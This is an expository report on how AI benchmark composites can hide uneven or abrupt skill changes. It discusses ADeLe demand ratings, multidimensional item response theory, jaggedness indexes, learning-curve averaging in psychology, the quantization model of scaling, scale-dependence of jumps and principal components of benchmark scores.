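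Each level is supposed to be much harder than the one below. The supplement to the journal version, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), ties the levels to how rare an ability is among people. At level 3, a group of 1,000 people should have a better than 95% chance of including someone who can answer correctly, and at level 4 the group would need 10,000 people for the same chance.

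OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. Five people rated a sample and then agreed on joint ratings, which had an average correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's. Using an AI model to help define a test for other AI models may be circular. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that the rubrics reduce this circularity because human experts wrote them and the rating model only applies them.

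To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues plot its success rate at each level and find the level at which it would answer half the questions correctly. They use only questions that rate at least as high on that scale as on any other. For knowledge of natural science, this left 3,785 questions, on which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3.

Unlike a percentage, an ability level doesn't depend on the mix of easy and hard questions. Llama answered 62% of those 3,785 questions correctly. If a tester repeated the 699 hardest ones 500 times, Llama's average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each difficulty level would stay the same, and so would its ability of 4.3. Each model's level is also calculated from its own answers alone, so adding a new model doesn't change older models' ADeLe profiles, though it can change their ECI scores.

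The ratings show that benchmark labels can be unreliable. The ADeLe Team, which developed the method, compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with those they did measure, and found no overlap for nine of them. That result depends on a strict standard, under which a benchmark measures an ability only if it covers a wide range of difficulty in that ability and avoids demanding others. A benchmark that fails this standard can still distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but a profile that uses the benchmark's name as the name of a skill could be misleading.

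#### Predicting success on new questions

If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should help predict which questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard it is to guess the answer. They compared this approach with a predictor based on numerical summaries of the question's words, and with a Llama model they trained on the full text of the questions.

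They scored the predictors by AUROC (a different measure from Fourati's AUC). AUROC is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to one that it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate of the 15 models.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word summaries | Trained Llama model |
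|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The ratings predicted success no better than the trained Llama model on familiar tasks, but they did better on unfamiliar ones. A model's average score can't predict which questions it will get right, because it gives every question the same chance of success. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is not the share of correct predictions.

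Predictions on unfamiliar benchmarks were worse for the reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. AUROC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of this to the benchmarks having too few questions hard enough for the best models.

These results support the ratings more than the profiles, because the predictors learned from each question's ratings and never used the 18 ability levels. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of the measures predicted success almost as well as all 19. The other 13 may still be useful, because a skill that few questions require can matter a great deal to someone who needs it.

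#### Size and reasoning

The profiles of the 15 models show that different abilities improved with different design changes. Knowledge scores depended mostly on size, with larger models scoring higher. The reasoning models scored higher in logic and mathematics, learning and abstraction, and picking out relevant information. They also did better at understanding other minds, which Zhou and colleagues found surprising. Some of these gains appeared even in a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that DeepSeek had trained to imitate a larger reasoning model.

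Spatial reasoning was an exception, since the small reasoning models did poorly at it. Size also helped less among the largest models, with little difference between the two largest in either the Llama or the DeepSeek family.

A composite score could rise by the same amount for a model that had gained knowledge and for one that had learned to reason, but a per-skill profile would show the difference. The evidence for what caused each gain is weaker, because nobody took one model and changed only its size or only its training, and the models differed in other ways too. The result for understanding other minds comes from only about 300 questions. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, so the results don't show how the models of 2026 differ.

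#### Where the ability levels are weak

Strong models are hard to place on these scales because the set has so few very hard questions. The ADeLe Team's published curves use only 19 level 5 questions for attention, compared with 699 for natural science. If a model still succeeds most of the time at level 5, its ability is above the range the questions cover. Zhou and colleagues extend the curve by assuming that success falls to zero at level 20, and they give that assumption as much weight as all the real answers together. For the best models, the assumption can largely determine the ability level, so a jump from one such model to the next would be hard to measure.

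The rule for choosing questions can also make an uneven model look more even. Suppose a question rates 4 for mathematics and 3 for chemistry. A model that is excellent at mathematics but knows no chemistry gets it wrong. The failure lowers its mathematics score but doesn't count toward its chemistry score, because the question's mathematics rating is higher. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in their journal supplement that the estimates may be less reliable when questions mix several demands.

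### Estimating several abilities at once

Multidimensional item response theory deals with mixed questions by estimating all the abilities together. The ECI formula gives each model one ability. The multidimensional version gives it several, and each question can depend on some abilities more than others:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₖθₖ − d)))

Here θ₁ to θₖ are the model's abilities, w₁ to wₖ show how much the question depends on each, and d is the question's difficulty. With only one ability, this has the same form as the ECI formula.

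This version is compensatory, meaning that strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. If a question has a difficulty of 2 and weights of 1 for both algebra and planning, a model with abilities of 2 in algebra and 0 in planning has a 50% chance of answering correctly, the same as a model with 1 in each.

Other versions don't allow this trade-off. One treats algebra and planning as separate steps and multiplies the chances of passing each. If each step has a difficulty of 0, the lopsided model passes the algebra step 88% of the time and the planning step 50%, so it answers correctly 44% of the time. The balanced model passes each step 73% of the time and answers correctly 53% of the time. The choice of formula affects how much a weak ability lowers the chance of a correct answer, so the same answers can lead to different profiles.

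#### Thirty-five abilities in mathematics

*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong et al., 2026) applied this approach to mathematics. It divided the subject into 35 abilities, some of them topics such as algebra and others ways of thinking such as solving problems in several steps. A language model tagged each question with the abilities it requires, and experts reviewed all the abilities and 10% of the tags. The researchers then ran 41 models on three mathematics benchmarks and marked each answer right or wrong.

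Their calculation starts by comparing the model with the question on each ability:

x = q × (θ − b) × c

The value q is 1 if the question requires the ability and 0 if it doesn't. The model's ability is θ, the difficulty is b, and c is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a question requires algebra and planning, with b at 0.5 for both and c at 1. A model whose θ is 0.8 in algebra, 0.4 in planning and 0.9 in geometry gets 0.3 for algebra, −0.1 for planning and 0 for geometry, which the question doesn't require.

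A small neural network turns the 35 values of x into a chance of success. Zhang and colleagues built it so that a higher ability can never lower that chance. The network learns from the data how strengths and weaknesses combine, which avoids choosing a formula in advance but makes the combination harder to inspect.

One way to test the profiles is to check whether different benchmarks rank the models similarly on the same ability. Only 19 of the 35 abilities could be tested this way, because the others did not have more than ten questions in all three benchmarks. For 14 of the 19, the correlation between rankings was above 0.5 for every pair of benchmarks, and the median correlation was 0.66, which is reasonable agreement. Zhang and colleagues also found that scores were unreliable for abilities with fewer than ten questions.

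They then predicted answers to unseen questions. Average AUROC was above 0.81 for new questions from the same benchmark. For questions from another benchmark, the range is 0.77 to 0.81 in the results section but 0.77 to 0.86 in the abstract. In physics, chemistry and computer science, AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.79.

The methods that Zhang and colleagues beat were very weak. They didn't know how difficult the new questions were, so they assigned them all the same difficulty. A standard model with a single ability then predicts the same chance of success for every question, so its AUROC has to be 0.5.

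The score also doesn't show whether the differences between models' profiles matter. Some abilities may mark questions that are hard for every model, and a predictor using only that information could still rank a model's likely successes above its likely failures. A fairer test would give all 41 models the same average profile and measure how much worse the predictions became. If the predictions barely changed, the 35 abilities would mostly describe the questions rather than the models.

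Estimating everything together also makes each profile depend on the other models. Zhou and colleagues warn in their supplement that such estimates can change when testers add new models, which happens often in AI. A model's profiles published in April and October might therefore show different abilities even though the model had stayed the same. To avoid this, testers would need to keep the question settings fixed, as Epoch AI does for its domain indexes, or recalculate the old profiles whenever they add models.

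### Comparing models with people

Morris and colleagues make the scores for different skills comparable by measuring each one against human performance. They take a model's score x, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's scores vary:

z = (x − μ) / σ

A z-score of 1 means the model scored one standard deviation above the average person on that skill. Any z-score above a chosen limit C becomes C, and any below −C becomes −C. With C set at 3, a z-score of 8 becomes 3. Without this step, one skill at which computers far outperform people could dominate the profile. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of these limited z-scores, so a model that beats people by the same margin at everything has a J of 0.

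An example of the method uses two Google models and two tests: AIME, a 15-question mathematics contest, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME score (human average 6.24, standard deviation 3.5) | 13.20 | 14.25 | +1.05 |
| AIME z-score | 1.99 | 2.29 | +0.30 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score (human average 64.2%, standard deviation 22.8 points) | 41% | 75% | +34 points |
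| ARC-AGI-1 z-score | −1.02 | 0.47 | +1.49 |
| Mean z-score | 0.49 | 1.38 | +0.89 |
| Jaggedness index J | 1.50 | 0.91 | −0.60 |

Measured in human standard deviations, visual reasoning improved about five times as much as mathematics. The mean rose by 0.89, three times the gain in mathematics but well below the gain in visual reasoning. With only two tests, J is half the gap between their scores, so it fell as the weaker skill caught up.

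Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration of the method. It would be weak evidence that Gemini became more even in general, because a third test could have reversed the result.

The human groups also differ. The people who take the AIME are strong mathematics students, and Morris and colleagues call them an expert baseline. Comparing Gemini with the general public would give it a much higher z-score in mathematics and therefore a larger J.

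The mathematics test also left little room for improvement. Full marks on AIME give a z-score of 2.50, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's successor could score at most 0.51 higher, however much better it was at mathematics. Given the improvement in visual reasoning, J was bound to fall. Even a model with full marks on both tests would have a J of about 0.47, because full marks on ARC-AGI-1 give a z-score of only 1.57.

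#### What the index can miss

Limiting the z-scores can hide jumps that matter for safety. Suppose a model has z-scores of 3 in hacking and 1 in writing, and its successor has 6 and 1. J stays at 1.0 with a limit of 3 but rises to 2.5 without one. Morris and colleagues call the limit "somewhat arbitrary" and suggest tying it to the top 1% or 0.1% of people. They also suggest using medians, which extreme scores affect less. The top 1% corresponds to a z-score of about 2.3, which Gemini 3 Pro has already almost reached in mathematics.

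J is itself an aggregate, so it can hide changes in individual skills. If people average 50 on each of the five skills, with a standard deviation of 10, the invented models B and C from the introduction have J values of 0.65 and 0.64, despite the jump in mathematics and the loss in translation.

Morris and colleagues suggest that large changes in J between successive versions could give early warning of safety problems. A large change would be worth investigating, but a small one wouldn't be reassuring. The z-scores for each skill are more useful for finding jumps and losses, and should also be published without the limit.

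### How finely to divide the skills

A profile can show a change only if it has a category for the skill that changed. ADeLe leaves out working memory because its designers think it is largely uninformative about AI. Prunty and colleagues include it among their 18 capabilities, which cover memory, self-control, objects and space, and social skills. They chose abilities that most jobs require and left out specialist skills. Both teams rate questions in much the same way, but ADeLe would not show an improvement in working memory separately, and the Prunty profile has no obvious category for a gain in chemistry knowledge, which ADeLe does.

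Skills can be divided into a small number of broad categories or thousands of narrow ones. Morris and colleagues note that theories of human cognition have about 10 to 20 broad abilities, while an official US list has 232 work activities and a European one has about 14,000 skills. Narrower categories can reveal changes that a broad one would average away. For example, a model's mathematics score could stay the same if it improved at algebra but got worse at geometry.

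Each extra category also leaves fewer questions for the others. The table below assumes 2,000 questions split equally among the skills and uses the square-root formula from the introduction. The last column shows roughly how far apart two models' scores must be, when both are near 50%, for the difference to be distinguishable from sampling error.

| Skills | Questions per skill | Standard error of one score | Change that stands out |
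|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 2.5 points | 7 points |
| 18 | 111 | 4.7 points | 13 points |
| 35 | 57 | 6.6 points | 19 points |
| 200 | 10 | 15.8 points | 45 points |

The invented 24-point jump in mathematics is easy to see with 400 questions and still visible with 57, but it can't be distinguished from noise with ten. The 11-point loss in translation is already indistinguishable from noise with 18 skills.

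The obvious remedy is to ask more questions. Zhou and colleagues note in their supplement that a person can answer only a limited number, while a model can answer 16,000. A question can also count toward several skills, as in *Beyond Scores*. That gives each skill more questions, but the scores then share some of their errors, so a few unusual questions could make several skills appear to jump together.

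Testers could use broad categories to decide whether a change is real and narrower ones to look for its source. If they search 200 skills and find a surprising loss in one, testing that skill again with new questions would show whether the loss was luck.

### Publishing the result for each question

Readers can choose their own categories only if they can see which questions each model got right. *Rethink Reporting of Evaluation Results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) asked researchers to break down their results by the features of the questions and to publish the outcome for every question as well as the average.

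With those records, a translation agency could check only the languages it uses, and a safety researcher could pick out questions on hacking that a benchmark had filed under coding. Anyone could also compare two models question by question. None of this is possible with only a published average. However, future models may train on the questions once they are public. Publishing only question numbers and results would reduce that risk, but then outsiders couldn't sort the questions by skill.

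Some groups now share more of their data. Microsoft says the ADeLe ratings are available online, and Prunty and colleagues have published their rubrics, ratings and code. These materials describe what each question demands, but outsiders still need the models' answers to build a profile. Epoch AI lets anyone download the results behind its Cyber ECI, but these are benchmark scores rather than answers to individual questions.

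Developers in general show less sign of change. Zhang and colleagues had to run 41 models themselves to learn which questions each one answered correctly, and Zhou and colleagues ran 15. In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues wrote that standard benchmarks rarely come with ratings of what each question demands. None of these projects counted how many developers publish results for each question, so they can't show how widely the proposal has been adopted.

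## Theory: when averaging turns abrupt changes into a smooth curve

A jump of h points in a skill with weight w raises the composite by w × h. The 24-point jump in mathematics from the introduction, which added 4.8 points to a mean of five skills, would add 1.2 points to a mean of 20 skills and 0.24 points to a mean of 100. A composite with many components can therefore rise smoothly even if it contains many large jumps, as long as they come at different times.

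### Twenty skills that switch on

Suppose a tester tracks 20 equally weighted skills for 20 months. Models score 0 on a skill until they learn it and 100 from then on. Each newly learned skill adds 5 points to the mean score, so the shape of the curve depends only on when the skills are learned. The table shows the mean score for three sets of learning dates and, in the last row, for skills that improve gradually.

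| How the skills change | Month 0 | Month 4 | Month 8 | Month 12 | Month 16 | Month 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill switches on each month | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Most switch on near the middle | 0 | 5 | 25 | 75 | 95 | 100 |
| All switch on in month 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Every skill gains 5 points a month | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |

If the skills switch on at even intervals, the mean rises in small steps that approximate a straight line. If the switches cluster around the middle, the mean follows an S-curve. When all the skills switch on together, the mean jumps by the full 100 points. The jump is smaller when only some of them coincide. For example, a new training method that switched on five skills in one month would raise the mean by 25 points.

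The top and bottom rows are identical, although every skill improves abruptly in one and gradually in the other. A smooth mean is therefore not evidence of either gradual improvement or hidden jumps in the individual skills, though it is evidence against many skills jumping at the same time. To tell the two rows apart, the tester needs the profile of individual skill scores. In month 8, the abrupt row has eight skills at 100 and twelve at 0, while the gradual row has all twenty at 40.

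A change in the mean puts some limits on how much individual skills can have changed. If the mean rises by 30 points, at least one skill must have risen by 30 or more, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. A small rise in the mean is compatible with a much larger gain in one skill. If the mean rises by 4 points and no skill gets worse, a skill with weight w can have gained at most 4/w points, which is 20 points with five equally weighted skills and 80 with twenty. A skill can gain even more if others get worse. In the invented example, mathematics could gain 24 points only because translation fell.

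### Learning curves in psychology

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. They often plot the average performance of a group of people or animals learning a task, and the average usually rises gradually. *Slow or sudden*, a review of research on learning, traces the objection to such averages back to the 1930s, when Krechevsky insisted that valid information about behaviour could come only from studying individuals. According to *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* (Smith and Ell, 2015), William Estes warned in a 1956 paper on what group curves can and can't show that infinitely many kinds of individual curve could produce the same average.

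Estes also worked out when averaging preserves the shape of a curve. According to the textbook chapter *Combining Information from Multiple Participants*, his rule is that each parameter must either stand alone or multiply something that depends only on time. Straight lines, y = a + bx, where x is time, meet this condition, so averaging them gives another straight line. Exponential curves, y = a + be^(−cx), don't, because c is inside the exponent.

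For example, suppose one learner halves its errors every session and another halves them every ten sessions. Their average error falls by 28% in the first session. If it kept falling at that rate, about 4% of the original error would remain after ten sessions, but 25% actually remains, nearly all of it from the slow learner. The average curve flattens even though each learner keeps halving its errors at the same interval. Psychologists seem to have made a similar mistake for years. They believed that practice followed a power law, in which the proportional rate of improvement falls over time, until Heathcote and colleagues looked at individuals in 2000 and found that exponential curves fitted better. According to the chapter, they attributed the power law's earlier popularity to averaged data.

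The ECI's S-curve also fails Estes's rule, because its slope and difficulty parameters are both inside an exponent. A benchmark with a shallow slope could therefore consist of many narrow skills, each of which models acquire abruptly at a different level of ability.

#### Lining up the jumps

Smith and Ell demonstrate the problem with a simulation of 50 learners. Each one guesses with about 50% accuracy until a sudden insight raises its accuracy to nearly 100%. The insights come at different times, so the average accuracy rises gradually even though no individual learner's does.

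The proposed remedy is an old method called a backward learning curve. The analyst finds the point at which each learner began a long run of good performance, lines up all the records at that point, and then takes the average. This makes the jump visible again for the imaginary learners. It also revealed a jump in an experiment where volunteers had to discover a rule for sorting striped patterns. Their average accuracy rose by 40 percentage points between one block of six trials and the next.

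Lining up the records can also exaggerate a jump. The block just before the good run can't contain a high score, because then the run would have started earlier. Smith and Ell checked for this bias by simulating learners whose true ability they knew, and concluded that the bias explained almost none of the rise. Applying the method to AI would require a similar check, because if an analyst lined up 20 noisy benchmark series at the largest gain in each, the average would jump at that point even if every skill were improving steadily.

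#### How often individual learning is abrupt

Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam made the best-known case for abrupt learning in *The Learning Curve* (2004). They examined records from individual animals and found that performance often jumped from its starting level to its final level within one to ten trials. The group average rose gradually, which was not typical of any individual animal.

Other researchers have found less abrupt learning. Harris, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, used the method suggested by Gallistel and colleagues to analyse how rats learned to approach a food dispenser. Individual rats often did not respond at first, but once they began, their response rate rose relatively gradually. A formula in which learning grows smoothly from the first trial, but does not show in behaviour until it passes a threshold, fitted the records equally well. A late start in responding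 is therefore weak evidence that learning started late. Strict scoring rules on AI tests can similarly keep a score at zero while the underlying ability grows.

A single group can also include both learners who improve suddenly and learners who improve steadily. *Behavioral Repertoire Influences the Rate and Nature of Learning in Climbing* sorted the learning curves of a few climbers by eye. Four climbers improved continuously, two or possibly three improved suddenly, and one didn't improve at all. With so few people and no formal test for separating the types, the study is weak evidence of how common each type is.

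Individual records have their own problems, mainly noise. Almost fifty years after Estes warned about group curves, *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits* (Estes and Maddox, 2005) weighed the risks of using individual data against those of using averaged data. AI testers face the same trade-off when choosing between narrow skill scores and composites.

#### Averaging over strategies

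An average can also mix different ways of doing the same task. *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) describes Siegler's 1987 experiment on how young children add small numbers. The accepted theory was that they count up from the larger number, so a child adding 3 and 6 thinks "6, 7, 8, 9". If so, the time taken should rise in a straight line with the smaller number, and the average over all trials did.

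Siegler also asked the children how they had found each answer. They described five strategies, and reported counting up from the larger number on only 36% of trials. The timings supported their reports: the theory explained 86% of the variation in solution times on trials where children reported counting up, but less than 40% for each of the other strategies. The averaged times had fitted a theory that was wrong about most of the trials. Similarly, a good fit between a single-ability formula and a table of average benchmark scores doesn't by itself prove that a single ability produced the scores.

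### Discrete skills in neural networks

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and its loss measures how bad those predictions are. As developers add parameters or training data, the average loss falls smoothly along a power law, so that each doubling cuts it by about the same percentage. Yet some abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that the smooth curve is an average over many small jumps, which would explain both observations.

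"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a basic skill, and the network has either learned it or not. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others because predictions need them more often, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. The paper also assumes that how often quanta are needed follows a power law, with a few needed constantly and many needed rarely.

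#### From skill frequencies to a power law

Number the skills from the most to the least frequently used. The chance that a prediction needs skill k is then

pₖ = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where α controls how quickly the frequencies fall, and ζ(α+1) is a constant that makes the chances add up to 1. Suppose each prediction needs exactly one skill, and its loss is b before the network learns that skill and a afterwards. Learning skill k lowers the average loss by pₖ × (b − a), which is again a weight multiplied by the height of a step. After the network has learned the first n skills, the average loss is

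L(n) = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …) ≈ a + (b − a) n^(−α) / (α ζ(α+1))

The approximation replaces the sum over unlearned skills with the area under the curve k^(−(α+1)) from n onwards, which is n^(−α)/α. The part of the loss that learning can remove therefore falls as a power law in the number of skills learned, even though each skill is learned abruptly. The table shows this calculation for α = 1.

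| Skills learned | Predictions that need an unlearned skill | Predictions that need the latest skill |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 3.0% | 0.15% |
| 100 | 0.60% | 0.006% |
| 200 | 0.30% | 0.0015% |

Each time the number of learned skills doubles, the remaining loss roughly halves. By the hundredth skill, each step is far too small to see in the average, even though anyone who needs that skill sees the model go from lacking it to having it.

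Two more assumptions connect the number of skills to the size of the network and its training data. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its parameter count, N, so the removable loss falls as N^(−α). If the network needs a fixed number of examples, τ, to learn a skill, then with D training examples it learns every skill for which D × pₙ is at least τ. Because rarer skills appear in fewer examples, the number of skills learned grows only as D^(1/(α+1)), and the removable loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 0.4, the exponents are 0.4 for parameters and about 0.29 for data.

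#### An artificial task with 500 skills

To test whether real networks can behave like this, Michaud and colleagues invented a task called multitask sparse parity. The input is a string of zeros and ones. The first 500 digits contain a single 1, whose position indicates which of 500 subtasks the network must do. Each subtask has its own three positions among the remaining 100 digits, and the network must determine whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. The researchers made the subtask frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4.

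One test of the theory used small networks with 10 to 500 neurons and, separately, training sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples. As either grew, the average loss fell along an approximate power law. On individual subtasks, the loss stayed flat and then dropped sharply once the network or the data set passed a certain size. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, as the theory predicts, though the results for network size were noisier than those for data.

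This is good evidence that the mechanism can work, but the researchers built the main conditions for it into the task. They made the task out of separate skills and chose frequencies that follow a power law. Parity also makes sharp drops much more likely than a task where partial knowledge helps, because a network that has learned two of the three positions still can't do better than guessing.

#### Individual tokens in language models

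Michaud and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They measured the loss on about 10 million individual tokens for seven models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the parameters that store the vocabulary. For the six smallest models, the average loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, which means that doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 6%. The largest model didn't fit the trend.

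On some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. The losses also did not split into separate groups for solved and unsolved tokens, as they should if each token depended on a single skill that a model either has or lacks. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta, each of which improves the prediction a little.

That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because enough small hidden steps can look like any smooth curve, as with the twenty skills but at a finer level. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that an underlying smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also point out that even the sharp drops could be noise, and that training several models of each size would help settle this.

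They looked for the quanta more directly by sorting 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly. They calculated how a training step on each token would adjust the model's parameters, then grouped tokens that produced similar adjustments, on the theory that such tokens use the same internal mechanisms. Many of the groups made sense, such as one containing tokens that continue a numbered sequence.

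If the theory is right, the sizes of these groups should also follow a power law. On a chart with logarithmic axes, size plotted against rank should fall with a slope of about −1.08, given the exponent of 0.083. The researchers measured a slope of −1.24, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more. This is compatible with the theory but hardly confirms it, especially since they produced similar-looking curves by simulating the grouping process with a lot of noise.

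#### Later work and rival explanations

The quantization model describes which skills a network ends up with, but it doesn't derive their order from the way networks learn. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) addresses this gap by representing each parity subtask as a separate mathematical function and solving the equations for a simplified network that learns them. It arrives at the same exponents as Michaud and colleagues for training time, data and parameters, and adds one for computing power, α/(α+2). This makes the theory more convincing for the parity task, but it can't show that language also consists of separate skills.

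The power law doesn't settle that question either, because other theories also predict one. Michaud and colleagues mention several, including one by Sharma and Kaplan that derives the power law from the number of dimensions in the data, without discrete skills. The case for quanta would be stronger if particular abilities still changed sharply when researchers repeated the training and used a finer measure of performance.

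If the theory holds, it explains both gradual and abrupt progress on benchmarks. As models grew, scores would rise gradually on a benchmark whose skills are far apart in the order models learn them, and would jump on one that depends on a single skill or on several learned at about the same time. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers might predict when a skill will appear by estimating how often it helps with predictions in the training text, though nobody can yet do this reliably if the quanta themselves are in doubt.

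### Does a jump depend on the scale?

The arithmetic so far assumes that the height of a step means something. There is a serious argument that it often doesn't:

1. Benchmark points are not equal units of ability. Going from 40 to 50 may take more or less improvement than going from 80 to 90, depending on which questions the designer included.
2. A score therefore supports a ranking of models, but not a claim about how much better one is than another.
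3. Any rescaling that keeps the models in the same order is consistent with that ranking, and some rescalings create jumps while others remove them.
4. Without a reason to prefer one scale, there is no fact of the matter about whether an ability jumped.

Suppose five successive models score 20, 24, 28, 68 and 72 on a test with 100 questions. The fourth model gains 40 points because it is the first to learn a technique that 40 of the questions depend on. If the test had included only four of those questions, the same models would have scored 20, 24, 28, 32 and 36 out of 64, with no jump.

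Statistical models don't avoid this problem. The ECI's units are evenly spaced only because its designers assumed a particular S-shaped curve, and a different curve could stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

The argument applies more to jumps than to the regressions and plateaus that a composite might also hide. If a model's translation score falls, it falls on every scale that keeps scores in the same order, and a skill that stays exactly the same does so on every scale. Regressions and true plateaus therefore don't depend on which of these scales is used, though noise and saturation can still distort the scores. Calling something a jump means comparing the sizes of gains, which can change with the scale.

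The choice of scale can also reverse the direction of a composite score. In the invented example, the mean rose from Model B to Model C because gains totalling 31 points in mathematics, coding and chart reading outweighed a loss of 11 in translation. If the translation scale were stretched to three times its length between 50 and 61, the loss would be 33 points and the mean would fall, even though each skill would still change in the same direction as before.

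The third premise also needs qualifying, because a continuous rescaling can shrink a true discontinuity but can't close it. A discontinuity has no intermediate values to spread out. This distinction is useful for training runs, where researchers can save and test a model thousands of times, but much less useful for public releases, which may be months apart. Any rising series of five scores has gaps, and there is always a scale on which those gaps are equal.

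#### Comparisons that survive rescaling

A jump can be identified by comparing a skill's latest gain with its past trend, but a gain that breaks the trend on one scale may continue it on another. The evidence is much stronger if other models have crossed the same range. Suppose Developer X's model goes from 28 to 68 in one release, while Developer Y needed four releases and two years to cover the same range. Any rescaling that makes X's gain look small must also shrink Y's two years of progress, and X will still have covered in one release the range that took Y four.

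The same idea can be used to compare different skills. A tester can convert each gain into the time that earlier models took to cross the same range of scores. If a new model's gain in mathematics equals 18 months of earlier progress and its gain in coding equals four months, the comparison doesn't depend on how either test spaces its points, but it does depend on how quickly earlier models were improving. It also requires earlier models that cover the range. There may be none for a model that has just set a record, which is the kind of model people most want to check for jumps. Human comparison groups, such as those Morris and colleagues use, can help in that case, although the choice of group affects the size of the gain.

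Another option is to use units that have meaning outside the test, such as METR's time horizon. An hour of human work is the same length whichever benchmark a task comes from. But researchers still have to decide whether equal steps in ability correspond to equal numbers of minutes or of doublings. METR has estimated horizons of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. That single update added more minutes than all earlier progress combined, but only about 1.3 doublings, which is a large gain but well short of a break from the earlier trend. Estimates this high are also very uncertain because METR has few tasks that long.

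Whether to count progress in minutes or doublings depends on the purpose, but many practical questions don't require a choice. Someone who wants to give a model ten-hour software jobs like those in METR's tests needs to know how often it will finish one. If the two estimates are right, Opus 4.6 will succeed more than half the time and Opus 4.5 less than half.

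## Comparing many models at once: one general ability or several

A composite score hides little if models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others. Most tables of many models' scores on many benchmarks show strong agreement between benchmarks. Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation between each pair of about 15 benchmarks, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

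Language models' scores on different tests correlate more strongly than people's do. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) found an average correlation of 0.73 across 591 models and 12 tests. They put the average correlation between tests of different human abilities at about 0.45 to 0.50. Psychologists summarise the human correlations with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in people's scores.

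### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises a large table of benchmark scores with a few numbers per model. Each principal component gives every model one number, a weighted sum of its scores, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The first component uses the weights that make these numbers vary as much as possible between models. The second does the same, except that its numbers must be uncorrelated with those of the first.

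Researchers usually report the share of the total variation that the first component captures. If n benchmarks are on a common scale and every pair has the same correlation r, that share is

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With 15 benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance is 7% if the benchmarks are unrelated, 53% if the correlation between them (r) is 0.5, and 75% if r is 0.73. A large first component therefore mostly reflects a high average correlation and isn't separate evidence that one ability causes the scores.

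Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the benchmark scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The first component, which Epoch AI calls "general capability", captured about half the variation in scores. All its weights were positive, so a higher score on any benchmark raises a model's score on this component. The largest weights were similar, ranging from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, which tests science questions, to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, which tests research-level mathematics.

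Even a table of random numbers has a largest component, so Epoch AI compared each component with those from random tables of the same shape, a check called parallel analysis. The first component was far larger than chance would produce. The second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. These are the largest weights in the second component:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
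| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated firm | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Physical reasoning about pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

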